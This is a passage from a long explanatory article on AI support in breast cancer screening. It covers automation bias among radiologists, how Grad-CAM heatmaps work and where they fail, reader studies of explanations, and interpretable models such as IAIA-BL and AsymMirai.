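In Cologne, 12 of the last 40 AI suggestions were wrong, and in Nottingham the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. No screening programme would buy a system with such high error rates, but researchers use these sets because the errors they want to study are rare in practice. If the AI misses a tenth of cancers, a radiologist who sees about 34 women with cancer a year would need about four years to see 14 whose cancer the AI had missed.

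The same radiologist would see three or four such cancers a year. If her sensitivity on them fell as much as it did in Nottingham, she would miss about one more cancer each year because of the AI. Under the assumption in the table, she would also find three that she would otherwise have missed. The Nottingham figures apply to cancers that the AI misses, so using them to forecast how many cancers a programme will miss would greatly overstate the harm.

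The fall may not be the same size in practice either. Radiologists who see many cancers in a test become more suspicious. The radiologists who originally read the 758 Swedish mammograms, in ordinary screening, had a sensitivity of 61 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. Without AI, those in the experiment had a sensitivity of 81 per cent and a specificity of 67 per cent, probably because they had gradually realised how many of the women had cancer. With AI, their sensitivity fell to 75 per cent, still well above that of the original readers. Some of the sensitivity that AI support appears to remove in such experiments may therefore come from extra suspicion that radiologists do not have in ordinary screening.

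The Nottingham readers were also unusually suspicious without AI, since a typical reader wanted to recall 11 of the 14 healthy women with false alarms. They always read without AI first, so the order of the two rounds could explain some of the change. Hall lists other limits that the researchers acknowledge, including the small number of normal cases that the AI read correctly and the readers' limited experience with AI.

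But a laboratory experiment could also understate the fall. Participants who see the AI fail on almost half the cases have good reason to distrust it, and they know that researchers are tracking their eyes. A radiologist who has seen the AI be right for months has much less reason to double-check it. No experiment has yet shown which of these influences is stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?* rates the Cologne and Nottingham results as "signals", meaning findings from single or limited studies that still need confirmation. It adds that the lack of strong evidence of harm is not evidence of safety, because researchers usually design trials to detect benefits.

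MASAI is still the best evidence on the overall effect in practice. It found that the interval cancer rate with AI support was non-inferior to the rate without it, within the trial's margin. This does not rule out that radiologists detected fewer of the cancers the AI missed, because better detection of other cancers could have offset that loss.

### Reducing the errors radiologists copy

Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. The simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the score at which the software marks a region. However, this produces more marks, and readers in Nottingham took a median of 34 seconds over examinations with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds for those with none.

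Dratsch suggests showing radiologists how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions (RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023)). Training alone may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given language model advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

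Hospitals can also measure the AI's miss rate themselves. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of mammograms that represents its own patients. This could reveal that a software update had raised the miss rate before radiologists had copied many of the AI's errors, although it would not make their judgments more independent of the AI.

The effect of automation bias also depends on the number of readers. In a simulation of several ways to use AI in screening, *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* found that automation bias improved the results of single readers but worsened those of several readers together. A likely reason is that two radiologists who rely on the same software miss more of the same cancers, which removes much of the benefit of having two.

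Pascal Baltzer, another Viennese radiologist, proposes running the AI in the background as a triage system, according to AuntMinnie's 2023 report. Vara's safety net already works similarly for high scores, but its normal tag does not.

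## Heatmaps shown beside the AI's advice

Heatmaps are meant to show a radiologist which parts of the mammogram influenced the AI's advice, which might help her notice when the advice is wrong. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods for making them, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), and tested it on everyday photographs. Engineers can apply it to a finished network without retraining.

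### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Neural networks for images usually contain filters that each detect one pattern. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high numbers where the pattern is strong. The network's final layers turn the last feature maps into a score.

Grad-CAM works backwards from that score:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the score *y* for cancer.
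2. For every cell in every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how much *y* would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map. This gives the map a single weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero.

If *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the number in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, and each map has *Z* cells, the weight and the heatmap are

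*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*), summed over all cells, and

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)), summed over all feature maps.

The software then stretches this grid over the original image and colours it.

Imagine a tiny network that divides a mammogram into four parts and has two feature maps, one for spiky edges and one for smooth outlines:

| Part of the image | Spiky edges | Gradient | Smooth outlines | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Actual contribution to the score |
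|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 12 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 1 for spiky edges and −1 for smooth outlines. Grad-CAM therefore scores the top left as 1 × 4 − 1 × 0 = 4 and the bottom left as 1 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 3. The top right scores −2, which the last step replaces with zero. A radiologist would see two warm areas of nearly the same colour.

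In the last column, each number is multiplied by its own gradient instead of the average gradient. If the network adds up these products, the score is 5, and the bottom left lowered it by 5. This network counts spiky edges as evidence for cancer in the top left but against it in the bottom left. Averaging the gradients hides this difference, so Grad-CAM colours the bottom left as though it had raised the score.

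Draelos and Carin (2020) described this flaw in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies cell by cell, as in the last column. They proved that it highlights only areas that raised the score, if the network calculates the score from its last feature maps in a single layer. On photographs, Grad-CAM often produced larger and smoother warm areas than HiResCAM. The two methods agree for networks that average each feature map before calculating the score, because every cell in a map then has the same gradient. Whether a hospital's heatmaps have the flaw can therefore depend on a detail of the network's design that a radiologist would have little reason to know.

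### Where, but not why

Even a heatmap without this flaw may not show which feature of the highlighted area the network responded to. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Grad-CAM could easily locate the cat in a photograph, but its coarse map did not show why the network had classified it as a tiger cat. Similarly, a warm colour over the mass on Anna's mammogram would not show whether the network had responded to the spiky edge or to something else there.

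The colours are also easy to misread. Engineers usually rescale each heatmap so that its highest value is 1, so the warmest spot can look as alarming on a mammogram with a low score as on one with a high score. Because the method removes negative values, the radiologist doesn't see what counted against cancer. The grid can also be coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss, it had 14 by 14 cells. On an image 21 centimetres high, each cell would be 1.5 centimetres high, three times the width of the five-millimetre cancer described earlier from the Swedish trial. A network designed for mammograms can have a finer grid.

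Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with another method, guided backpropagation, to show more detail. The resulting pictures showed the cat's stripes and pointed ears. These details looked much more like reasons for the model's answer, but later tests cast doubt on the pictures.

### Tests of faithfulness

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a test in which researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and make the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. According to Draelos and Carin, plain Grad-CAM passed this test, but the detailed combination failed because it gave convincing pictures even for networks with random weights.

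A method can pass this test and still produce an unfaithful heatmap. In the four-part example, changing the weights would change the Grad-CAM column, but Grad-CAM could still colour an area that had lowered the score.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of such tests depend on the images used. It pointed out that nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like for an ordinary image. Its experiment used constructed pictures containing more than one object, including a shape and a digit. One network was trained to recognise the shape and another the digit, so the researchers knew which object each heatmap should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

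Mammography researchers often compare heatmaps with lesions outlined by radiologists. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of explanation methods. In one of these studies, Cerekci and colleagues found that the heatmap's warmest point fell inside the outlined lesion in 41 per cent of cases with Grad-CAM and in 30 and 35 per cent with two related methods.

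These figures hardly improved when Cerekci and colleagues counted only the cancers the network had classified correctly. With Grad-CAM, the warmest point still lay outside the lesion in about six of ten cases. Either the heatmap misrepresented the network, or the network had reached the right answer from tissue outside the lesion. The test cannot show which happened because it measures whether the heatmap is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the network.

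Tissue outside a lesion can be useful to some networks, such as the models in the review that predict a woman's future risk of cancer. For cancers diagnosed within about a year, such a model seemed to respond to something like a visible lesion, but for cancers more than three years away it responded to general features of the breast, such as density. A lesion outline would be the wrong standard for these longer-term predictions.

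Five of the 14 studies offered only heatmaps or other explanations that looked reasonable. Seven measured the quality of the explanations on the researchers' own data, and two tested them on data from elsewhere. The review found no study of whether explanations improved radiologists' decisions, although two earlier reader studies had examined this for mammograms.

### The Milan experiment

The same group ran its own reader study between March and June 2024. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026) reports the results. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first without AI, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The sessions were at least a month apart.

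The AI's advice was a category similar to those of BI-RADS, the scale used in the Cologne experiment. For 60 of the mammograms (30 per cent), the researchers secretly moved this category up or down by one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports two kinds of error on these mammograms. Sometimes the radiologist saw the wrong advice before deciding and followed it. At other times she read the mammogram first, then saw the advice and changed a correct answer to match it.

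| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct first answer after wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Both errors fell by about half. On the mammograms with unaltered advice, accuracy was 86.2 per cent without AI and 90.1 per cent with AI and heatmaps. The AI's advice and the heatmaps were added together, so this comparison doesn't show how much the heatmaps contributed.

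The two rows are nearly identical, which is surprising because many researchers recommend reading the images before seeing the AI's advice to protect against automation bias. AuntMinnieEurope lists an initial reading without AI as a possible part of a safer workflow. Yet radiologists who had already given a correct answer abandoned it in about a third of cases. The veterinary radiologists described earlier were much less willing to change their answers. A shift of one category may be easier to accept than a finding one has not seen. The errors counted in the two rows differ slightly, so the comparison cannot rule out some benefit from reading first, but it provides little evidence of one.

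Radiologists with the least experience followed wrong advice in 41.7 per cent of cases without heatmaps and 20 per cent with them. The most experienced did so in 30 per cent of cases without heatmaps and about one in six with them. Each figure is based on 60 decisions by the only two radiologists at that level of experience, so the fall among the least experienced, from 25 decisions to 12, could have come largely from one person.

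### What else could have halved the errors

Every radiologist saw the heatmaps in the third session, after reading the same mammograms twice and seeing AI advice that was often wrong. A month's gap makes particular images harder to remember, but the radiologists could still remember that the advice was unreliable. If that made them more cautious, their errors would have fallen even without heatmaps. The researchers could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of this experience by showing half the radiologists the heatmaps in the second session and withdrawing them in the third.

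Half the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Because cancer and wrong advice were both so common, radiologists had good reason to study every heatmap closely. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers therefore present the experiment as a controlled demonstration, not an estimate of how common these errors are in practice.

The altered advice may also have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. The researchers changed the AI's category but not the network's calculation. If the heatmaps came from that calculation, they fitted the original category better than the one on the screen. Suppose the network had rated a spiky mass highly suspicious and the researchers lowered its category by one. The heatmap would still highlight the mass, giving the radiologist a good reason to reject the lower category.

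When a network really misses a cancer, its filters have probably responded only weakly at that spot, so the heatmap is less likely to highlight it. The Milan experiment therefore cannot show whether heatmaps would have helped the Nottingham readers find the cancers their AI missed.

### Why the odds ratios are weaker than the counts

The researchers also estimated the effect of heatmaps with a statistical model. The odds ratio was 0.56 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71) for following wrong advice and 0.61 (0.48 to 0.78) for changing a correct answer.

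These figures do not match the counts. Without heatmaps, radiologists followed the wrong advice 65 times and resisted it 115 times, so the odds of following it were 65/115, or 0.57. With heatmaps, the odds were 32/148, or 0.22. The odds ratio for heatmaps versus no heatmaps is therefore 0.38. The same calculation for changed answers gives 0.41.

Multiplying the odds of an error without heatmaps by the model's 0.56 would give 43 errors in 180 cases instead of 32, a reduction of about a third rather than a half.

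Statistical adjustment moved the odds ratio closer to 1 in this experiment, even though the same six people read the same mammograms in both sessions, which left little to adjust for. Adjustment often weakens an effect when the groups differed from the start, but models that allow for differences between readers usually move an odds ratio further from 1.

A simple calculation from the counts gives a confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.62, which is twice as wide as the reported one on a logarithmic scale. The model may have included decisions where the advice was unaltered, in addition to the 360 in the first row of the table, which could explain both the narrower interval and the weaker effect. Alternatively, it may have let the effect vary with experience, in which case 0.56 might describe only one group of radiologists. Either way, the adjusted figures support a smaller reduction than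 the rough halving seen in the counts.

### Experiments in which explanations gave little protection

An earlier experiment, reported in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), avoided the problem of a fixed order by assigning participants to groups at random. The participants were 92 radiologists recruited online, about two thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each gave a BI-RADS category to each breast on 15 mammograms. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each breast, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong.

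The researchers ran two studies on this material. In the first, one group saw only the suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both a heatmap and a chart. The chart showed how much features such as the shape and margin of a mass had supposedly influenced the suggestion. In the second study, all participants had both explanations. Some first watched a video that praised medical AI, criticised it or did both, and others watched no video.

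Across both studies, radiologists chose the right category in 78 per cent of cases when the suggestion was right and in 28 per cent when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos significantly affected their errors. Overall, the radiologists were right 64 per cent of the time, less often than the suggestions (73 per cent).

The groups averaged only about 13 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. A benefit as large as the one in Milan would have been harder to miss. If heatmaps had halved the errors people made when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the overall error rate would have fallen by about ten percentage points.

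Participants opened the heatmap in 83 per cent of the cases where it was available, and most often looked at it before the AI's suggestion. They opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9 per cent of cases. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion and gave the right answer spent longer than average on the case (89 seconds against 79), but this does not show that the extra time caused the better decisions.

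But a senior radiologist, not a network, had drawn these heatmaps by hand over the areas most likely to look abnormal. Participants were in effect seeing a colleague's opinion about where to look, presented as the AI's explanation, and they still followed most of the wrong suggestions. The finding is therefore better evidence about how people use coloured images than about Grad-CAM. More than half of the participants also had little recent practice, reading fewer than ten mammograms a week, and participants worked on their own screens instead of clinical monitors.

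Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues describe two ways explanations can fail. A busy radiologist may look only for details that support what she already intends to do. A sophisticated explanation may also make the system seem sound, so she accepts its advice without checking it.

Federico Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for the general problem that adding an explanation to an AI system can leave decisions no better or make them worse. *Rams, hounds and white boxes* (2023) reported it in experiments with 12 radiologists who read knee scans and 44 people who read ECGs. An explanation that makes advice more persuasive helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong, so the overall result depends on how often the AI is wrong, as it does with automation bias.

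The largest randomised test comes from general hospital medicine. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rely on a patient's age. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with heatmaps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants were not radiologists, so they may have been less able to recognise when a heatmap highlighted an irrelevant part of a chest X-ray.

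Other experiments do report benefits. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* used 200 mammograms, each cropped around one suspicious, biopsied mass. About half the masses were malignant. The radiologists already knew where to look and had only to judge whether the mass was cancer. They received heatmaps and a number showing how certain the network was. The heatmaps came from a different method, which covers parts of the image and measures how the network's output changes.

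AI advice with explanations significantly helped doctors in internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays, but helped radiologists only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. In Milan, errors also fell most among the least experienced. Explanations may be most useful to people who don't yet know where to look, but they are also the least able to judge whether a highlighted area matters.

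Heatmaps can help some readers, but there is only weak evidence that they reliably protect radiologists from wrong advice. The most favourable result comes from six people who always saw the heatmaps last, while the two experiments with random assignment found no clear protection. Pesapane, who led the Milan study, warns trainees that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises them to treat it as a prompt to look again and never as reassurance.

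### Tested accuracy or explanation?

If heatmaps don't reliably protect radiologists, perhaps hospitals should stop asking for them and judge the system only by how often it is right. The philosopher Alex John London defended a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and trials have shown that some treatments backed by convincing theories are useless or harmful. Doctors have therefore learned to trust careful tests more than explanations.

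Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam applied a similar argument to heatmaps in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021). A warm area on an X-ray contains many features, and the clinician has to guess which of them the network used. She will probably guess the one she would have used herself. She then gains confidence in the system without any evidence that it is right.

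Pesapane and colleagues reach a similar conclusion at the end of their review of mammography. They warn of an "illusion of understanding" and think it reasonable to accept an opaque network if its users test it strictly. They want researchers to set the conditions for acceptance in advance, check the system on different machines and in different populations, and keep monitoring it once hospitals use it.

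A defender of explanation can reply that a test measures the software's average accuracy, while a radiologist has to decide about one woman. Software that is right for 95 per cent of women may be wrong for her because of an old scar or an unusual mammography machine.

Good test results do not prove that a network has learned about disease either. If the test images contain the same misleading clue as the training images, a network that relies on the clue will still do well. The models that recognised a chest drain instead of a collapsed lung are one example, and Draelos and Carin mention others, including a network that identified horses from a copyright watermark. Heatmaps that repeatedly highlight a drain or a watermark can expose the problem before the system is used on patients.

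This is the best argument for heatmaps, but it applies mainly to the engineers and hospitals that examine a system before they use it. They can search hundreds of heatmaps for a pattern and then test their suspicion, for example by removing the drain from the image and checking whether the score changes. A radiologist reading one mammogram has a single heatmap, little time and no way to run such a test.

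For her, a heatmap is useful only if it helps her tell right advice from wrong advice. In PRAIM, about 9 of every 100 alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis. Suppose, for illustration, that radiologists find the heatmap convincing in 80 of every 100 correct alerts:

| False alerts with a convincing heatmap | Chance of cancer before seeing it | Chance of cancer after a convincing heatmap |
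|---|---|---|
| 70 in 100 | 9% | 10% |
| 20 in 100 | 9% | 28% |

In the first row, the radiologist learns almost nothing from the heatmap, though it may impress her. In the second, she learns a great deal, even if nobody can show that the heatmap is faithful to the network's calculation. Researchers could measure these shares by showing radiologists heatmaps for past alerts with known outcomes. They would need to use the network's own mistakes, since mistakes simulated by altering the category or having a colleague draw the heatmap may be easier or harder to recognize.

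Explanation and validation are therefore less opposed than the dispute suggests. A hospital that wants radiologists to rely on heatmaps has to test the heatmaps as well as the scores. Even with tested heatmaps, Carin's radiologist could not say what the network had responded to in tissue that looked ordinary.

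## Mammography models built to show their reasons

Some researchers build networks whose calculations a person can follow, so that nobody has to guess from a heatmap what the network responded to. They call these models inherently interpretable. The numbers such a model uses to reach an answer are its explanation. *Beyond the black box*, a 2026 review of explainability in mammography AI, found that these models are rare and that few studies have involved human users.

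In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) describe one such model from Duke University. A radiologist first draws a box around a mass, because the model does not search the mammogram for cancer. IAIA-BL then assesses the mass by its margin, the edge where it meets the surrounding tissue. It distinguishes three types of margin: circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) and spiculated (spiky).

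### Comparing a mass with stored examples

IAIA-BL is a prototype network, which means that it compares each new image with small pieces of earlier ones, called prototypes. The final version has four circumscribed prototypes, three indistinct and four spiculated. It works like this:

1. A neural network divides the boxed image into 14 by 14 cells and describes each cell with 512 numbers.
2. Each prototype also consists of 512 numbers. For every cell, the program squares the differences between the two sets of numbers and adds them up. The total is the distance *d*.
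3. It converts each distance into a similarity, *s* = log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + *ε*)), where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The smaller the distance, the higher the similarity.
4. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities among the 196 cells.
5. It multiplies these averages by weights and adds them up to get a score for each type of margin: *C* for circumscribed, *I* for indistinct and *S* for spiculated.
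6. It combines the three scores into a malignancy score, *M* = −16*C* − 10*I* + 6*S*, and converts that into a probability of cancer, 1/(1 + e^(−(*M* − 155)/100)).

The radiologist sees the prototypes beside the parts of the new image that resemble them, and how much each prototype contributed to the prediction. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), a shorter paper on the same system, says that she can dismiss a prediction if the reasoning looks wrong.

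### One mass worked through

Suppose Anna's radiologist draws a box around the small spiky mass on her mammogram. The distances in this example are invented:

| Prototypes | Number | Distance | Similarity to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumscribed | 4 | 0.58 | 1 | 4 |
| Indistinct | 3 | 0.16 | 2 | 6 |
| Spiculated | 4 | 0.019 | 4 | 16 |

Training starts with a weight of 1 for prototypes of the margin type in question and −1 for all others, and then adjusts the weights. With the starting weights, the margin scores are:

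*C* = 4 − 6 − 16 = −18

*I* = 6 − 4 − 16 = −14

*S* = 16 − 4 − 6 = 6

The malignancy score *M* is therefore 288 + 140 + 36 = 464, which gives a probability of about 96 per cent. If the mass's similarities to the spiculated and circumscribed prototypes were swapped, *M* would be −64 and the probability about 10 per cent.

The radiologist can trace the 96 per cent to the similarity scores behind it. With these weights, each point of similarity to a spiculated prototype adds 32 to *M*, for a total of 512, and each point of similarity to a circumscribed one subtracts 12, for a total of 48. She can also look at the four stored examples and decide whether Anna's mass resembles them.

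She can also dispute the formula. A high indistinct score lowers the estimated risk, which Barnett and colleagues consider consistent with medical knowledge. But radiologists who use BI-RADS generally regard an indistinct margin as suspicious. She might therefore object to the −10, which she could not do with an opaque network because it shows no such number.

The probability alone would rarely change a doctor's recommendation. Barnett and colleagues point out that doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2 per cent chance of cancer, so they would recommend one whether the chance was 10 per cent or 96 per cent. They conclude that a decision aid has to give reasons. But the reasons would spare a woman a biopsy only if they convinced her doctor that the risk was below 2 per cent.

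### What radiologists taught the model

Four breast radiologists drew boxes around the masses in the Duke collection, and one labelled the margins. Pathologists determined which masses were cancerous. The researchers trained the malignancy formula last so that the diagnoses could not influence how the model classified margins.

The researchers first tried an existing prototype network that worked well on photographs of birds. It appeared accurate on mammograms, but some of its prototypes for spiculation showed healthy tissue. The researchers discovered this because they could look at the prototypes.

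To correct it, a radiologist marked exactly which parts of the mass margin mattered in each of 30 images. During training, the program penalised a prototype for matching anything outside those parts, or for matching a mass with a different type of margin. On images without these detailed marks, the program penalised matches outside the mass. Radiologists can also remove a prototype that doesn't show a medically relevant feature.

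The correction worked only in part. In the test images, 94 per cent of the area that most resembled a prototype lay inside the mass, compared with 51 per cent for the original prototype network and 45 per cent for Grad-CAM heatmaps of an opaque network. But only 41 per cent of that area lay on the parts of the margin that the radiologist had marked as relevant.

### AsymMirai

A later model, from a team that included several of the same researchers, simplifies an opaque system called Mirai. Mirai uses a woman's screening mammogram to estimate her risk of breast cancer over the next five years. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting*, a 2024 study, notes that it is unclear why Mirai performs well.

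Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (*AsymMirai*, 2024) tested Mirai by replacing the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other. The model then consistently predicted a low risk, even when the mammogram showed a lesion that needed follow-up. Its high scores therefore seemed to depend on differences between the two breasts.

AsymMirai uses only those differences. It processes the four images with the same kind of network as Mirai, then compares the left and right breasts at many locations. In each of the two views, it finds the window, a twenty-fifth of the image in size, where the breasts differ most. It averages the two differences to get the risk score and marks each window with a red box for the radiologist.

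The scores of the two models had a correlation of about 0.7, so one accounts for roughly half the variation in the other. Donnelly and colleagues reasonably call differences between the breasts "a key to Mirai's reasoning", but the other half of the variation is unexplained. Perfectly symmetrical breasts are also so unlike real ones that Mirai might behave oddly on them for other reasons.

The red box makes some mistakes easy to recognise. In one woman who did not develop cancer, AsymMirai had responded to an implant visible in only one of the two matching images. In another, the radiographer had positioned one breast poorly. Mirai correctly rated the first woman as low-risk, but it also overestimated the second woman's risk, and its output did not show why.

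AsymMirai was most accurate for women in whom it highlighted the same tissue at successive screenings. In 183 of these women, its area under the curve for cancer within three years was 0.92. However, only 549 of the 10,001 women with several screenings met this condition, and the researchers chose the cut-off for what counted as the same tissue after comparing several on the same data. The result still needs to be confirmed in other women.

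### The cost in accuracy

People often assume that a model has to give up some accuracy to be interpretable. Cynthia Rudin, who worked on both systems, has argued that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead of explanations of black boxes. The two systems provide some evidence on what that would cost, measured again as the area under the curve:

| Task | Interpretable model | Opaque model |
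|---|---|---|
| Type of margin | IAIA-BL: 0.951 | VGG-16: 0.947 |
| Whether a mass is cancer | IAIA-BL: 0.84 | VGG-16: 0.87 |
| Cancer within one year | AsymMirai: 0.79 | Mirai: 0.84 |
| Cancer within three years | AsymMirai: 0.68 | Mirai: 0.72 |
| Cancer within five years | AsymMirai: 0.66 | Mirai: 0.71 |

IAIA-BL was as good as models that don't show their reasons at identifying the type of margin, the task radiologists had helped train it for. It was slightly worse at recognising cancer, but the test included only 75 masses, so the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists scored 0.91 on the same masses. They had more information than the model, though they worked on ordinary computer screens.

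VGG-16 is also a weak baseline. It is a general-purpose image network, which the Duke team trained on the same few hundred masses, whereas the developers of Transpara used more than 200,000 examinations. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an interpretable model can match the systems that screening programmes use.

AsymMirai's loss of 0.04 to 0.05 is clearer because the test was much larger.

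Some of an opaque model's advantage may come from information that has little to do with the lesion. Barnett and colleagues suspect that VGG-16 could infer a woman's age from the density of her breasts. They call this confounding, although age does help to predict cancer. But the radiologist knows the woman's age too, and if she adjusts the score for it without knowing that the score already reflects it, she counts age twice.

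The accuracy of Mirai, the opaque model, also depends on where doctors use it. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, a 2025 review, reports a concordance index, a measure similar to the area under the curve, of 0.76 to 0.81 in American, Swedish and Taiwanese test data. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports 0.63 in Mexican women. That drop is larger than the gap between Mirai and AsymMirai, although the studies differ in other ways too.

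A hospital might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy if it could find out why a model was failing on its patients. AsymMirai only partly allows this. Its red box can reveal an implant, but it does not explain why the model performs worse in one group of women than in another. For cancer within three years, AsymMirai's area under the curve was 0.63 in African American women and 0.73 in white women. Mirai showed a similar gap (0.69 against 0.77).

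### Readable reasons that are wrong

Both systems still begin with an ordinary neural network. A person can follow IAIA-BL's calculation from the similarities onwards, but not how the network produced the 512 numbers for each cell. As with a heatmap, the radiologist has to guess which feature mattered, and two patches that both look spiky to her may have matched because of their brightness. The numbers for a cell also depend on pixels well outside it, so the patch on her screen may not contain everything that produced the match. AsymMirai similarly shows where the breasts differ most, but not how they differ.

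A model's agreement with a radiologist is only modestly reassuring. IAIA-BL's margin labels agreed with the Duke radiologist's more closely (a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement) than radiologists had agreed with each other in earlier studies (0.48 to 0.65). But the model had learned from that same radiologist's labels, and another expert might have disagreed with both.

Even a faithful and understandable reason can lead to the wrong answer. In one example from Barnett and colleagues, IAIA-BL classified a spiculated mass as circumscribed because it highlighted the smooth upper edge and missed the spikes along the lower edge. A careful radiologist would notice the omission, but a hurried one might check only the highlighted edge, find the explanation correct and move on. The researchers did not test which happens more often, and they suggest reader studies as future work.

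A model that reasons from named features also cannot assess a mammogram where those features are missing. Of the 1,136 masses in the Duke collection, the researchers excluded 579 because surrounding tissue obscured the margin and another 41 because their margin type was too rare. IAIA-BL can therefore assess fewer than half of the masses they collected. It would not help with Carin's mammogram either, because her radiologist has no mass to draw a box around. It explains Anna's case well, but her radiologist could already explain that case without it.

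### Clinical terms inside an ordinary network

Researchers can also look for familiar features in a network that wasn't designed to be interpretable. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) tried to identify what individual neurons, the network's small units of calculation, respond to. With two radiologists, they compiled 763 terms, about half of them from mammography. A second model, trained on mammograms and written reports, rated how well each image fitted each term. They labelled a neuron "calcification" if it responded most strongly to the images that fitted that term.

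Networks trained on mammograms had more neurons that matched clinical terms than networks trained on other images. Further training for a particular task strengthened some concepts, such as benign calcifications, but weakened others, such as breast density. The effect on breast density is useful for developers to know about because dense tissue can hide a tumour.

However, a label shows only that a neuron responds to images associated with a term, and the term comes from another opaque model. The label does not show that the neuron affected a particular woman's score. The method also cannot label a pattern that is missing from the list of terms, including any sign of cancer that radiologists have not yet described.

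### What radiologists want from an explanation

Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 46 doctors at hospitals in one metropolitan area. Twenty were residents, who are still training as radiologists, and about 14 were seniors with more than ten years' experience. Asked what makes a model explainable, they chose:

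| Feature | Residents | Senior radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions based on relevant image features | 70% | 86% |
| Heatmaps | 65% | 79% |
| Standard terms and scores, such as BI-RADS | 0% | 86% |

The seniors' answers support using models like IAIA-BL, which use terms that radiologists already share. They may value standard terms because they have spent years using them to write reports and settle disagreements. But a split of 86 per cent to nothing is so extreme that the residents may have misunderstood the option, and the finding needs repeating with a larger group. Most respondents worked mainly with CT and MRI scans, so breast radiologists might answer differently.

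Prototypes also had some support. Thirty-three of the 46 said that examples of similar cases helped them make decisions sometimes or most of the time. Only a third wanted counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

Forty-two respondents said they could not trust a model without explainability. Yet most also said an unexplained model could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. They may want explanations mainly while a model is unproven, or they may be willing to use a tool they do not fully trust.

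Ketabi and colleagues also asked what the doctors would do if a model contradicted their diagnosis. Sixteen of the 20 residents and 10 of the seniors said they would study its explanation. Many seniors, unlike the residents, would also ask a colleague or consult the literature. Those sources give them evidence from outside the model, which a radiologist needs when the model's explanation is clear but its answer is wrong.

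## Clinician and AI together compared with the AI alone

Most of the studies described so far compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who did not, so they don't show whether a clinician and AI together make better decisions than the AI alone. The pair should do better than either alone, because a radiologist can recognise some of the model's errors from information it did not have, such as a patient's history or a colleague's opinion. But if the AI alone is instead more accurate, patients who get their explanation from a clinician also get less accurate decisions.

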